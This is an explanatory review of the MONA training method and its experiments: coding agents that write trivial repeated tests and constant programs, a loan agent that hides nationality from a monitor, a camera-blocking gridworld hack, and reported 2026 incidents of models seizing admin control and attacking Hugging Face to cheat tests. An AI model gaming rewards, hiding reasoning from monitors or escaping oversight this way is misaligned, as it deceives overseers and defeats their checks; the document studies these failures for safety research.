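Ten copies of one easy test therefore get the same grade as ten varied tests, if all are correct. Suppose a program that solves the task takes 200 characters and passes every test, which scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A program that returns a constant might take only 40 characters and would score 0.92 if every test expected that constant. This hack needs both steps, because easy tests alone don't raise the reward and the constant program would fail a good set of tests. Ordinary training credits the easy tests with the extra 0.32, while MONA gives both sets of tests equal credit.

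After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent were making fewer obvious mistakes, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word, it tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces. Both agents' tests included some wrong expected outputs. By about step 500, the ordinary agent was hacking openly. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent solved the real problem by calling Python's sorting function, which took eight more characters and lowered its reward by 0.016. Later the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

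Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agent had a lower rewarded score than the ordinary agent but a higher true score, measured on held-out tests. The short horizon therefore reduced capability only as measured by the rewarded score. The paper plots the scores over about 1,500 training steps but doesn't tabulate the final values, so the direction of each gap is clearer than its size. The gap in rewarded score is partly due to the length penalty. Working programs are longer, so a MONA agent that passed all of its own tests would still get a lower rewarded score than a hacking agent.

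Gemini had already trained so much on similar problems that it had little left to learn. To make room for improvement, the team told the agent in both steps that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly affected exploration and learning. Without the instruction, ordinary training still led to the hack, but the MONA agent learned nothing new. MONA's improvement during training therefore depends on the instruction, even though its advantage over ordinary training doesn't. Some of that improvement probably came from learning to ignore the instruction rather than learning to program.

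The first-step grade also can't explain why the MONA agent wrote varied tests, because it doesn't reward variety. The agent most likely wrote varied tests from the start and continued to do so. Simple tests are easier to get right, so even training with a one-step horizon rewards some drift towards them, and that drift might appear in a much longer run. The MONA agent improved throughout the reported runs.

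The agent could also hack the reward in a single step by writing a program that recognizes each test input and returns a stored answer. MONA wouldn't discourage this, but the length penalty does. Storing ten answers of 40 characters each would reduce the reward by 0.8, which is most of the reward a program can get for passing its tests.

### Loan decisions under a rule

In the second task, an agent reads an invented loan application and writes a summary of the relevant facts. It then accepts or rejects the loan based only on the summary. The applicant's nationality must not affect the decision, so a monitor reads the summary and penalizes any reference to nationality. The decision earns +1 if it matches the label in the data and −1 if it doesn't.

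The data make breaking the rule profitable. The team first labelled each application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30 percent of the labels at random. Finally, they gave every applicant one of two nationalities according to the resulting label. Cash flow therefore agrees with the label 70 percent of the time and nationality 100 percent of the time. The best expected reward without nationality is

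$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

while an agent that uses nationality can reach 1.

Over five runs of each method, Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA's reward reached roughly the 0.4 that the rule allows, while ordinary training's rose well above it. The ordinary agent's summaries conveyed nationality indirectly, and the monitor didn't detect it, scoring both methods below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check whether nationality was influencing the decisions, the team swapped it in each application and left everything else, including the label, unchanged. If an agent relied entirely on nationality, its reward would fall from +1 to −1. The ordinary agent's reward dropped sharply, and the MONA agent's hardly changed.

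MONA lost as much as 0.6 in reward, or 30 percentage points of agreement with the labels. The lost accuracy is real in this invented world, because nationality does predict the label. But any training method that obeys the rule would lose the same amount, so the loss comes from the rule and not the short horizon. Since MONA came close to the ceiling, the short horizon caused little or no further loss. A lender would see a large loss of capability if it cared only about the labels, but none if it wanted the rule obeyed.

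Foresight could also help very little in this task. The monitor's penalty was near zero from early on, so the MONA agent had almost no signal from which to learn the first step. Its summaries already included income and expenses before training, so it could learn the rest in the second step, directly from the decision reward. When the team had an untrained copy of Gemini make the decisions from the MONA agent's summaries, the reward fell by about half. From 0.4, that would be a drop to 0.2, or from 70 to 60 percent agreement. Much of the agent's skill therefore lay in the second step. A task in which a good first step is hard to recognize would be a harder test of approval. The kind of approval also matters, since the hack returned when the team based approval on the decisions a frozen model went on to make.

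### Tasks where the horizon made no difference

Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction task, which they left out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each agent had a private limit on what it should pay in each auction. The winner earned the difference between its limit and the winning price. In every episode, each agent had the higher limit in exactly half the auctions. The team expected ordinary training, which can learn from the whole series, to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. They expected MONA, which learns from one auction at a time, to leave the agents bidding up to their limits.

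The ordinary agents tried colluding, and their rewards spiked when they did. But they never settled on it, and ended up bidding to their limits just as the MONA agents did. The team attributes this to the learning setup, which had to update two agents at once over long episodes. Similarly, in early versions of the coding task, the model seldom tried the hack, and both methods produced honest agents.

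Ordinary training found a hack in both published tasks, which the team had designed to make that likely. The results show that a short horizon can raise the true score in such cases, but not how often such cases arise in normal work. On a task where the rewarded score is accurate, or where training doesn't find the hack, a longer horizon has an advantage that these experiments were unlikely to reveal. Two steps is also very short for an agent. The team had tried more realistic settings, but at the time they struggled to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models.

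### When the cost is worth paying

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will get less reward than ordinary training "almost by definition", since only ordinary training optimizes the total reward. That holds for a perfect optimizer, though in the auctions the two methods produced the same result. They think the important loss is of very good strategies that no overseer would have predicted, such as AlphaGo's move 37. A MONA agent can still do better than its overseers, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, and the agent can explain its idea before the overseer rates it.

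In their view, whether to accept that loss depends on how likely a surprising strategy is to be harmful and how bad the harm would be. They judged the risk from early 2025 systems too small to justify using MONA and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where a developer can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Training against a weak monitor can select for violations that it misses. They concluded from the loan task that nobody should combine a monitor-like reward with a full horizon unless hidden reasoning is acceptable.

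The antibiotic comparison fits the loan task less well than it first seemed to. The team later noticed that they had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward in one run, so mentioning nationality earned a bonus. The agent still conveyed nationality indirectly, and the results were almost the same. The team suspects that Gemini's earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality. If so, the decision reward was enough to produce the hidden use of nationality, and removing the monitor from training would not have prevented it. The team did prevent it by keeping the decision reward from reaching the summary.

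Chatbot developers have trained with a horizon of one for years. In ordinary training on human ratings, such as that of Ouyang and colleagues, people rate single responses and no later turn of the conversation affects the reward, so this is close to myopic optimization of approval. MONA differs in that the ratings explicitly cover how useful the action will be later, and the reward can include an environment reward for the same step, such as the result of running a program. MONA's horizon is no shorter than in ordinary chatbot training. It loses capability when it replaces training that credits earlier steps for rewards received many steps later, which developers increasingly use for agents.

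### Whether multi-step hacking is still rare

In early 2025, a reader asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked. The team replied that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, let alone multi-step hacking. The paper also assumed that developers could, for the moment, probably detect and patch hacks before they did catastrophic harm.

Neither assumption has held up well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that exploits have become more numerous and involve more steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. This closely fits the definition of a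 multi-step hack, because the intermediate submissions matter for what they make possible later.

The most serious case happened during training. For more than two months in 2026, OpenAI models exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. Rogero writes that OpenAI didn't know about this until the system crashed in early July. The company patched the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

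The evidence doesn't show that every strong model hacks. Rogero describes mixed findings on whether more capable models hack more often, including one benchmark where they hacked less. The best agents in Gray Swan's tests rarely cheated. Many exploits, such as writing the expected answers into a program, take only one step, and MONA would not remove the incentive for them. But multi-step hacking by strong agents on hard tasks is no longer so rare that its rarity alone settles the question.

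Under MONA, an action that gains access for later use earns no reward unless the overseer approves of it, so training should stop reinforcing such actions. This makes the argument for the benefits of the paper's advice stronger than it was in early 2025. But we know little more about how much useful skill the agents in these incidents would lose, because they worked over far more than two steps and the two-step tasks can't measure that loss.

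### Later experiments on language models

Most follow-up work has had a different focus. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the paper's gridworld but not its language-model tasks. *Do models say what they learn?* trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on a variant of the loan task to test whether the model's written reasoning mentions the criterion it has learned to use.

*Steering RL Training* tested the approach that Farquhar and colleagues recommended trying first. It compared penalizing hacks suspected by a monitor, removing them from the training data, and *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer trains the model with a prompt that invites hacking and then removes the prompt. With a perfectly accurate monitor, the trained models avoided hacking and performed at least as well as a model trained where no hack was possible, so removing hacks need not reduce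 capability in that case. MONA is meant for cases where detection fails, as it did in the loan task.

For single-step hacks, Biddulph (who also worked on MONA) and Carroll tried another remedy in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026). They left the model's weights unchanged and had a second model rewrite the first model's instructions to raise the reward. In one of their three tasks, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint towards a wrong answer, and following the hint was rewarded. The rewritten instructions often stated such tricks in plain language, so another model could find and delete them. Deleting them lowered the rewarded score and raised the true score, as MONA did in the coding task. But this remedy works only if someone recognizes the trick in the instructions, while MONA removed the coding and loan hacks without anyone identifying them.

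## A gridworld where horizon and approval quality can be varied

The two-step tasks could not show how much a short horizon reduces performance on long tasks, or how accurate an overseer's forecasts have to be. The remaining experiment in the MONA paper uses a *gridworld*, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The board is simple enough that Farquhar and colleagues could compute the best behaviour exactly, set the optimization horizon to any length up to 50 steps, and add errors of a chosen size to the approval. In theory, a one-step horizon does not reduce performance when approval is perfect, but small errors in approval can reduce it greatly in a long task.

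### Perfect approval and expert approval

Let the *value* V*(s) of a situation s be the total reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect from there, on average. An action a that earns r(s, a) and leads to situation s′ is then worth

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[V^*(s')]$$

and a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q* is optimal. Suppose the overseer's approval equals the last term. MONA trains each action on its immediate reward plus approval, which add up to Q*(s, a), so a one-step horizon leads to the same choices as optimizing the whole episode. The capability cost is zero.

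Real overseers are less than perfect, so Farquhar and colleagues also consider an expert with a policy π and a value function V_π, the reward that the expert would go on to collect. If approval equals γE[V_π(s′)], MONA takes the action a_M with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval. The expert's own action is among the options, so

$$V_\pi(s) \le r(s,a_M) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[V_\pi(s')]$$

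The same inequality holds at s′ and at every later situation. Substituting it repeatedly into the right side replaces the expert's rewards with MONA's, until the right side is the total reward that MONA collects. A MONA agent therefore does at least as well as the expert from every situation, while a perfect imitator only equals the expert.

How far MONA can improve depends on what the expert could do next. Suppose an expert usually takes option A, which gives a reward of 0 now and 5 later. Option B gives 1 now, and the expert would get 6 afterwards, so MONA learns to take B. Option C gives 0 now, and the expert would get only 2 afterwards, though a much stronger player would get 20. MONA never learns to take C, because the approval is based on what the expert would get from there. An agent trained on outcomes could learn to get the 20, which makes C a simple analogue of AlphaGo's move 37.

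Both proofs are about the rewarded score. If the reward has a loophole, V* includes all the reward an agent could get through it, and an overseer who used V* as approval would teach the agent to hack. For MONA to improve the true score, the approval has to reflect what the overseer wants and leave out some of what is rewarded.

### How errors in approval add up

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, worked out how badly an agent can do when it acts on slightly wrong values. If the estimate is within ε of V* in every situation, and the agent always takes the action that looks best, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

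$$L \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof starts from the situation where the loss, L, is largest. The agent picks an action that looks at least as good as the best one. The estimate can be up to ε too high for the chosen action's result and up to ε too low for the best action's result, so this choice loses at most 2γε. After that step, the agent can lose at most L again, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

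With γ = 0.98 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0196/0.02 = 0.98. In the gridworld, the agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, so an overseer whose forecasts are never off by more than 0.01 could, in the worst case, make the agent lose almost all of that reward. With γ = 0.9, the same error could cause a loss of at most 0.18. The gridworld has no discounting, but its episodes last at most 50 steps. Each of the first 49 choices can lose up to 0.02, and the last can lose nothing because no steps follow it, so the bound is again 0.98.

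*Upper bounds on policy loss*, a chapter of online notes, gives a shorter proof and describes the bound as quite likely loose. The loss would reach the bound only if the overseer misjudged every step in the most harmful direction. An overseer who overrates every action equally does no damage, since the ranking of the actions stays the same. Random errors are worse than they may seem, because an agent that takes the highest-rated action tends to take overrated ones.

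Singh and Yee also warn that a policy with a small loss by this measure may not be close to succeeding. Heavy discounting gives a distant goal little value, so a policy that never reaches it loses little.

### Horizons between one step and the whole episode

A developer who doesn't trust the overseer's long-range forecasts can let the agent learn from a few steps of real reward and use approval only for what comes after them. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia. In terms of the horizon H, with the indices chosen so that H = 1 is MONA, the agent maximizes

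$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+H-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^{I}(s_j,a_j)\;+\;r^{A}(s_{i+H-1},a_{i+H-1})\Big]$$

Discounting always leaves distant rewards a little influence, whereas a window of H steps counts nearby rewards almost in full and later ones not at all. Later rewards can still influence training indirectly when H is 2 or more. With H = 2, training credits the first action with the reward at the second step, but the agent chooses its second action taking the reward at the third step into account. The reward credited to the first action therefore depends partly on rewards outside its window. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict but expect it to be milder than that of optimizing for the distant reward directly.

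A longer horizon usually means a higher rewarded score, but not always. In a three-step example from the paper, the agent's only choice is between an upper and a lower path at the start. An agent with a one-step horizon earns 91, the most possible, while an agent with a two-step horizon earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower path would produce this:

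| Horizon | Upper path, as the agent counts it | Lower path, as the agent counts it | Choice | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| 2 steps | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| 3 steps | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

Only the full horizon guarantees the highest rewarded score, so a developer can't estimate the capability lost with a ten-step horizon by interpolating between one step and the whole episode. The safety argument for short horizons is also limited, because an agent with a short horizon can still end up in a long hack if the opening moves happen to earn reward on their own.

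### Camera Dropbox

The Camera Dropbox gridworld is based on a toy model that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. An agent moves around a 4×4 board with two boxes it can push and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box falling in. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, but the agent earns 1 for each box that falls in and loses 0.01 per step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

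If the agent first pushes a box into the bottom row, the box blocks the camera's view. The agent can then push the other box into the hole without ending the episode, and push the blocking box in after it. To get a true score, Farquhar and colleagues use an ideal reward, hidden from the agent, of +1 for the first box and −1 for each further one. With assumed but plausible numbers of steps, and the step penalty included in both scores, the possible outcomes are:

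| Behaviour | Steps (assumed) | Rewarded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, camera clear | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Camera blocked, both boxes | 25 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| No box before time runs out | 50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Even a hack that uses all 50 steps earns a reward of 1.50, whereas one box always earns less than 1. But the extra reward comes well after the push that blocks the camera, so training reinforces that push only if the horizon is long enough to include the reward.

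The team computed the best policy under the ideal reward and used its value function as the approval. They simulated a worse overseer by adding random noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.9. For most runs they used value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the window to find the best action in every position. Because this involves no trial and error, the results show which behaviour each horizon makes optimal, but not how hard that behaviour would be to learn.

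With exact approval, the agent with a one-step horizon did the task as intended. As the horizon grew, hacking became more common. With noisy approval, agents with short horizons often failed the task, and a longer horizon helped because real rewards then replaced some of the forecasts. Even with a lot of noise, the team could find a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking.

A step away from a box is worth 0.02 less than a step towards it, because the agent has to come back. The large noise of 0.9 is 45 times this difference, which the approval needs to convey, so it is encouraging that some horizon still worked. But the team could check for hacking at every horizon, and a developer who can't detect hacks wouldn't know which horizon to stop at.

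With no approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but at short horizons they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. This may be because, under the environment's rules, the second box also earns a reward of 1, which even a one-step agent receives for the final push. If noise leads the agent to block the camera by accident, finishing the hack then earns an immediate reward.

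The safe range of horizons also depends on the hack. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A larger board lengthened both the intended task and the hack, and the overall pattern stayed the same. Nobody will know in advance how many steps the shortest hack takes in a real task, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

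The results for middle horizons are harder to interpret because, according to the paper's appendix, the gridworld agents received approval at every step of the window, whereas the M-step formula adds it once at the end. An agent with a long horizon could then gain by staying where approval is high.

### What the trained agents did

The team also trained neural networks by trial and error with PPO, ten times with MONA and ten times with ordinary training. Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, used the team's released data to calculate how often each behaviour occurred, and reported the rates in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* in March 2026.

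| Behaviour at the end of training (%) | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 91.5 | 0.0 |
| Did the intended task | 7.7 | 99.9 |
| Failed | 0.7 | 0.1 |

With the step counts assumed earlier, these rates give an average rewarded score of about 1.67 for ordinary training and about 0.90 for MONA, so MONA's capability cost is 0.77. On the true score, ordinary training averages −0.16 and MONA 0.90, so the cost is −1.06. As in the coding task, the sign of the cost depends on which score is used.

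The theorem predicts MONA's near-perfect result, because the approval came from a policy that could already solve the task. An overseer who could supply such approval for a real task would hardly need to train an agent. The experiment therefore confirms that the short horizon does not itself reduce performance in this task, but leaves open how much imperfect approval would reduce it.

The team also started MONA training from a policy that always hacked, to rule out that MONA had avoided the hack only because the policy never encountered it. The policy unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as MONA had needed from scratch. The team shows the best of three runs and says the other two were similar. This supports their claim that MONA removes the incentive to hack and doesn't merely steer exploration.

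### Approval from a learned model

Heath then replaced the exact approval with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers on recorded positions and actions. One estimated the probability that an episode would end in the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would end in a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so an action with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 got 0.4. He varied the amount of data, the horizon, the calibration of the probabilities and the length of training.

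None of the learned-approval settings brought back frequent hacking. In the best run, with a one-step horizon, the agent never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, 88 percentage points less than with exact approval.

Very little of that gap can be confidently attributed to learned approval. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, while the original ones lasted about a million. The best run had 1,536 steps, enough for about 31 full-length episodes, compared with at least 20,000 for a million steps. Heath describes the main problem as too little optimization.

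The agent's average true score of −0.363 is consistent with this. An episode that runs out of time scores −0.50, so if the agent succeeded in 11.9 percent of episodes and ran out of time in the rest, its average would fall between −0.38 and −0.32. The agent was mostly wandering around the board. An agent that seldom gets one box into the hole has hardly any chance to get two in, so we can also conclude little from the absence of hacking.

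The classifiers may still have been part of the problem. Moving towards a box and moving away from it lead to almost the same chance of eventual success, and a simple model trained on a few hundred examples could easily miss the difference. A run with exact approval and the same 1,536 steps would help separate the two explanations. If that agent also failed most of the time, the short training would be the cause. Heath instead compares his best run with the million-step results, and most of his settings had only one run each.

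His method also loses one of MONA's main advantages. MONA is meant for hacks that nobody can recognise, but somebody has to label past hacks to train his classifier to predict them.

### Ways to construct approval

Heath took up a question that Farquhar and colleagues had left for later work, namely how the source of the approval affects safety and capability. They list six ways to produce it, roughly from safest to least safe:

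| How the overseer rates an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves from there | The agent can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The overseer still has to see why the action helps |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly |
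| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator pays |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real | The same as ordinary training |

They expect that it will often be right to base approval on a prediction of how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, and they used this kind of approval in their language-model experiments.

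The last row follows from the definitions. If the approval for step i is the sum of the rewards that the agent later receives, then

$$r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i = r_i + \sum_{j>i} r_j = \sum_{j\ge i} r_j$$

and this is the total that ordinary training maximizes. The training algorithm still looks only one step ahead, but the overseer has already done the looking ahead for it. Step labels derived from outcomes fail as approval for the same reason.

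Replacing the agent's future self with a frozen model doesn't solve this, so hacking returned in the loan task when approval for a summary came from a frozen model's decision. The agent could no longer develop a private code with its own later step, so it learned to write more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality, and the frozen model rejected those applicants. The same strategy appeared under ordinary training. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary called her ratio of debt to income very low when she was Welsh, and warned about the thin margin when she was English.

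A prediction market could fail in a similar way, even though nobody observes the outcome before rating the action. Traders who noticed the hint in the summary would expect the decision to match the label and bid up the price. The overseer would then give the action high approval without learning why the price rose. A market is therefore safe only if the overseer can trust or check the traders' reasons.

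More accurate forecasts of the reward therefore bring the agent closer to the maximum reward and also closer to exploiting the reward's loopholes. The theorem about expert approval has the same problem, since an overseer gets an expert's exact value function by finishing the task and recording the reward.

### Ngo's objections and the replies

Richard Ngo argued against myopic training in 2020, more than four years before the MONA paper, mainly out of concern for capability. In ordinary training, a supervisor only has to recognise a good result and the algorithm works out which actions led to it, whereas myopic training requires the supervisor to know which actions are good before the results arrive. Even an ordinary email is easier to grade after the reply has come. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have taken its developers years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of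 each move.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that this is a significant handicap for anyone who can specify the reward correctly. But he thought that for goals many years away, someone has to predict the consequences anyway, and he preferred that the overseer do it rather than the agent. He also hoped that overseers could stay ahead of the agents they train, for example by combining several AI systems or having them debate each other. Most of the disagreement about how much capability is lost depends on whether that hope is realistic. An overseer who knows more than the agent can give approval close to the true values, so by the error bound little capability is lost, but one who knows less will hold the agent back precisely when the agent has found something new.

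Ngo's second objection was mathematical. For any approval function M, there is a reward that makes the same behaviour optimal under ordinary training:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma\max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

This reward is the part of an action's approval that later actions don't account for. Adding the discounted value of the next situation gives back M(s, a), so an ordinary agent trained on this reward would learn exactly the values in M. An agent may need to think far ahead to predict either the approval or the reward, and Ngo concluded that myopic training does not by itself produce short-sighted thinking. Shah accepted that conclusion but saw no reason to convert approval into a reward. The approval already indicates which action was good, and after the conversion the agent would have to work that out again.

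Ngo's point partly holds in the gridworld. His formula gives back the ideal reward when applied to the true values of actions under that reward, and ordinary training on it would also teach the agent to push in a single box. The good behaviour therefore came from the information in the approval. The language-model tasks are better evidence that the horizon matters, because both methods received identical rewards and only the ordinary agents hacked them. Ngo's equivalence doesn't cover that comparison, because his formula requires subtracting the later rewards, which nobody had done.

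Ngo also doubted that myopic training prevents manipulation. He imagined a model that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. To rate the opening paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, reads the propaganda in that prediction, and may be swayed by it. A vaguer prediction would protect the supervisor, but Ngo thought it would also be too vague to train a model on anything intricate, such as building a rocket. Evan Hubinger replied that this doesn't apply to pure imitation, where the model is trained to match the overseer's own answer and nobody rates the consequences. Ngo granted the point but didn't expect imitation to be competitive.

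Shah's main argument for approval was that its mistakes are less harmful. A slightly wrong reward can make a disastrous plan optimal, while slightly wrong approval usually makes a single action look a bit better than it is. His example was a boat-racing program that went in circles to collect points, which no person watching would have approved of. Ngo answered that a supervisor who notices bad behaviour can penalize it through the reward just as well. The gridworld results partly support Shah, because noisy approval often made short-horizon agents fail at the task, which is a loss of capability but not a disaster. But very noisy approval also caused some hacking, and random noise is an easier test than an agent trying to mislead its overseer.

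In a discussion after the MONA paper came out, Shah described how the method might work for an agent that operates a computer. He would let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, and let each step last perhaps as long as a hundred clicks. If the overseer approved a click on the wrong link, they would then see the wrong page and approve going back. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but far from useless, and took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.
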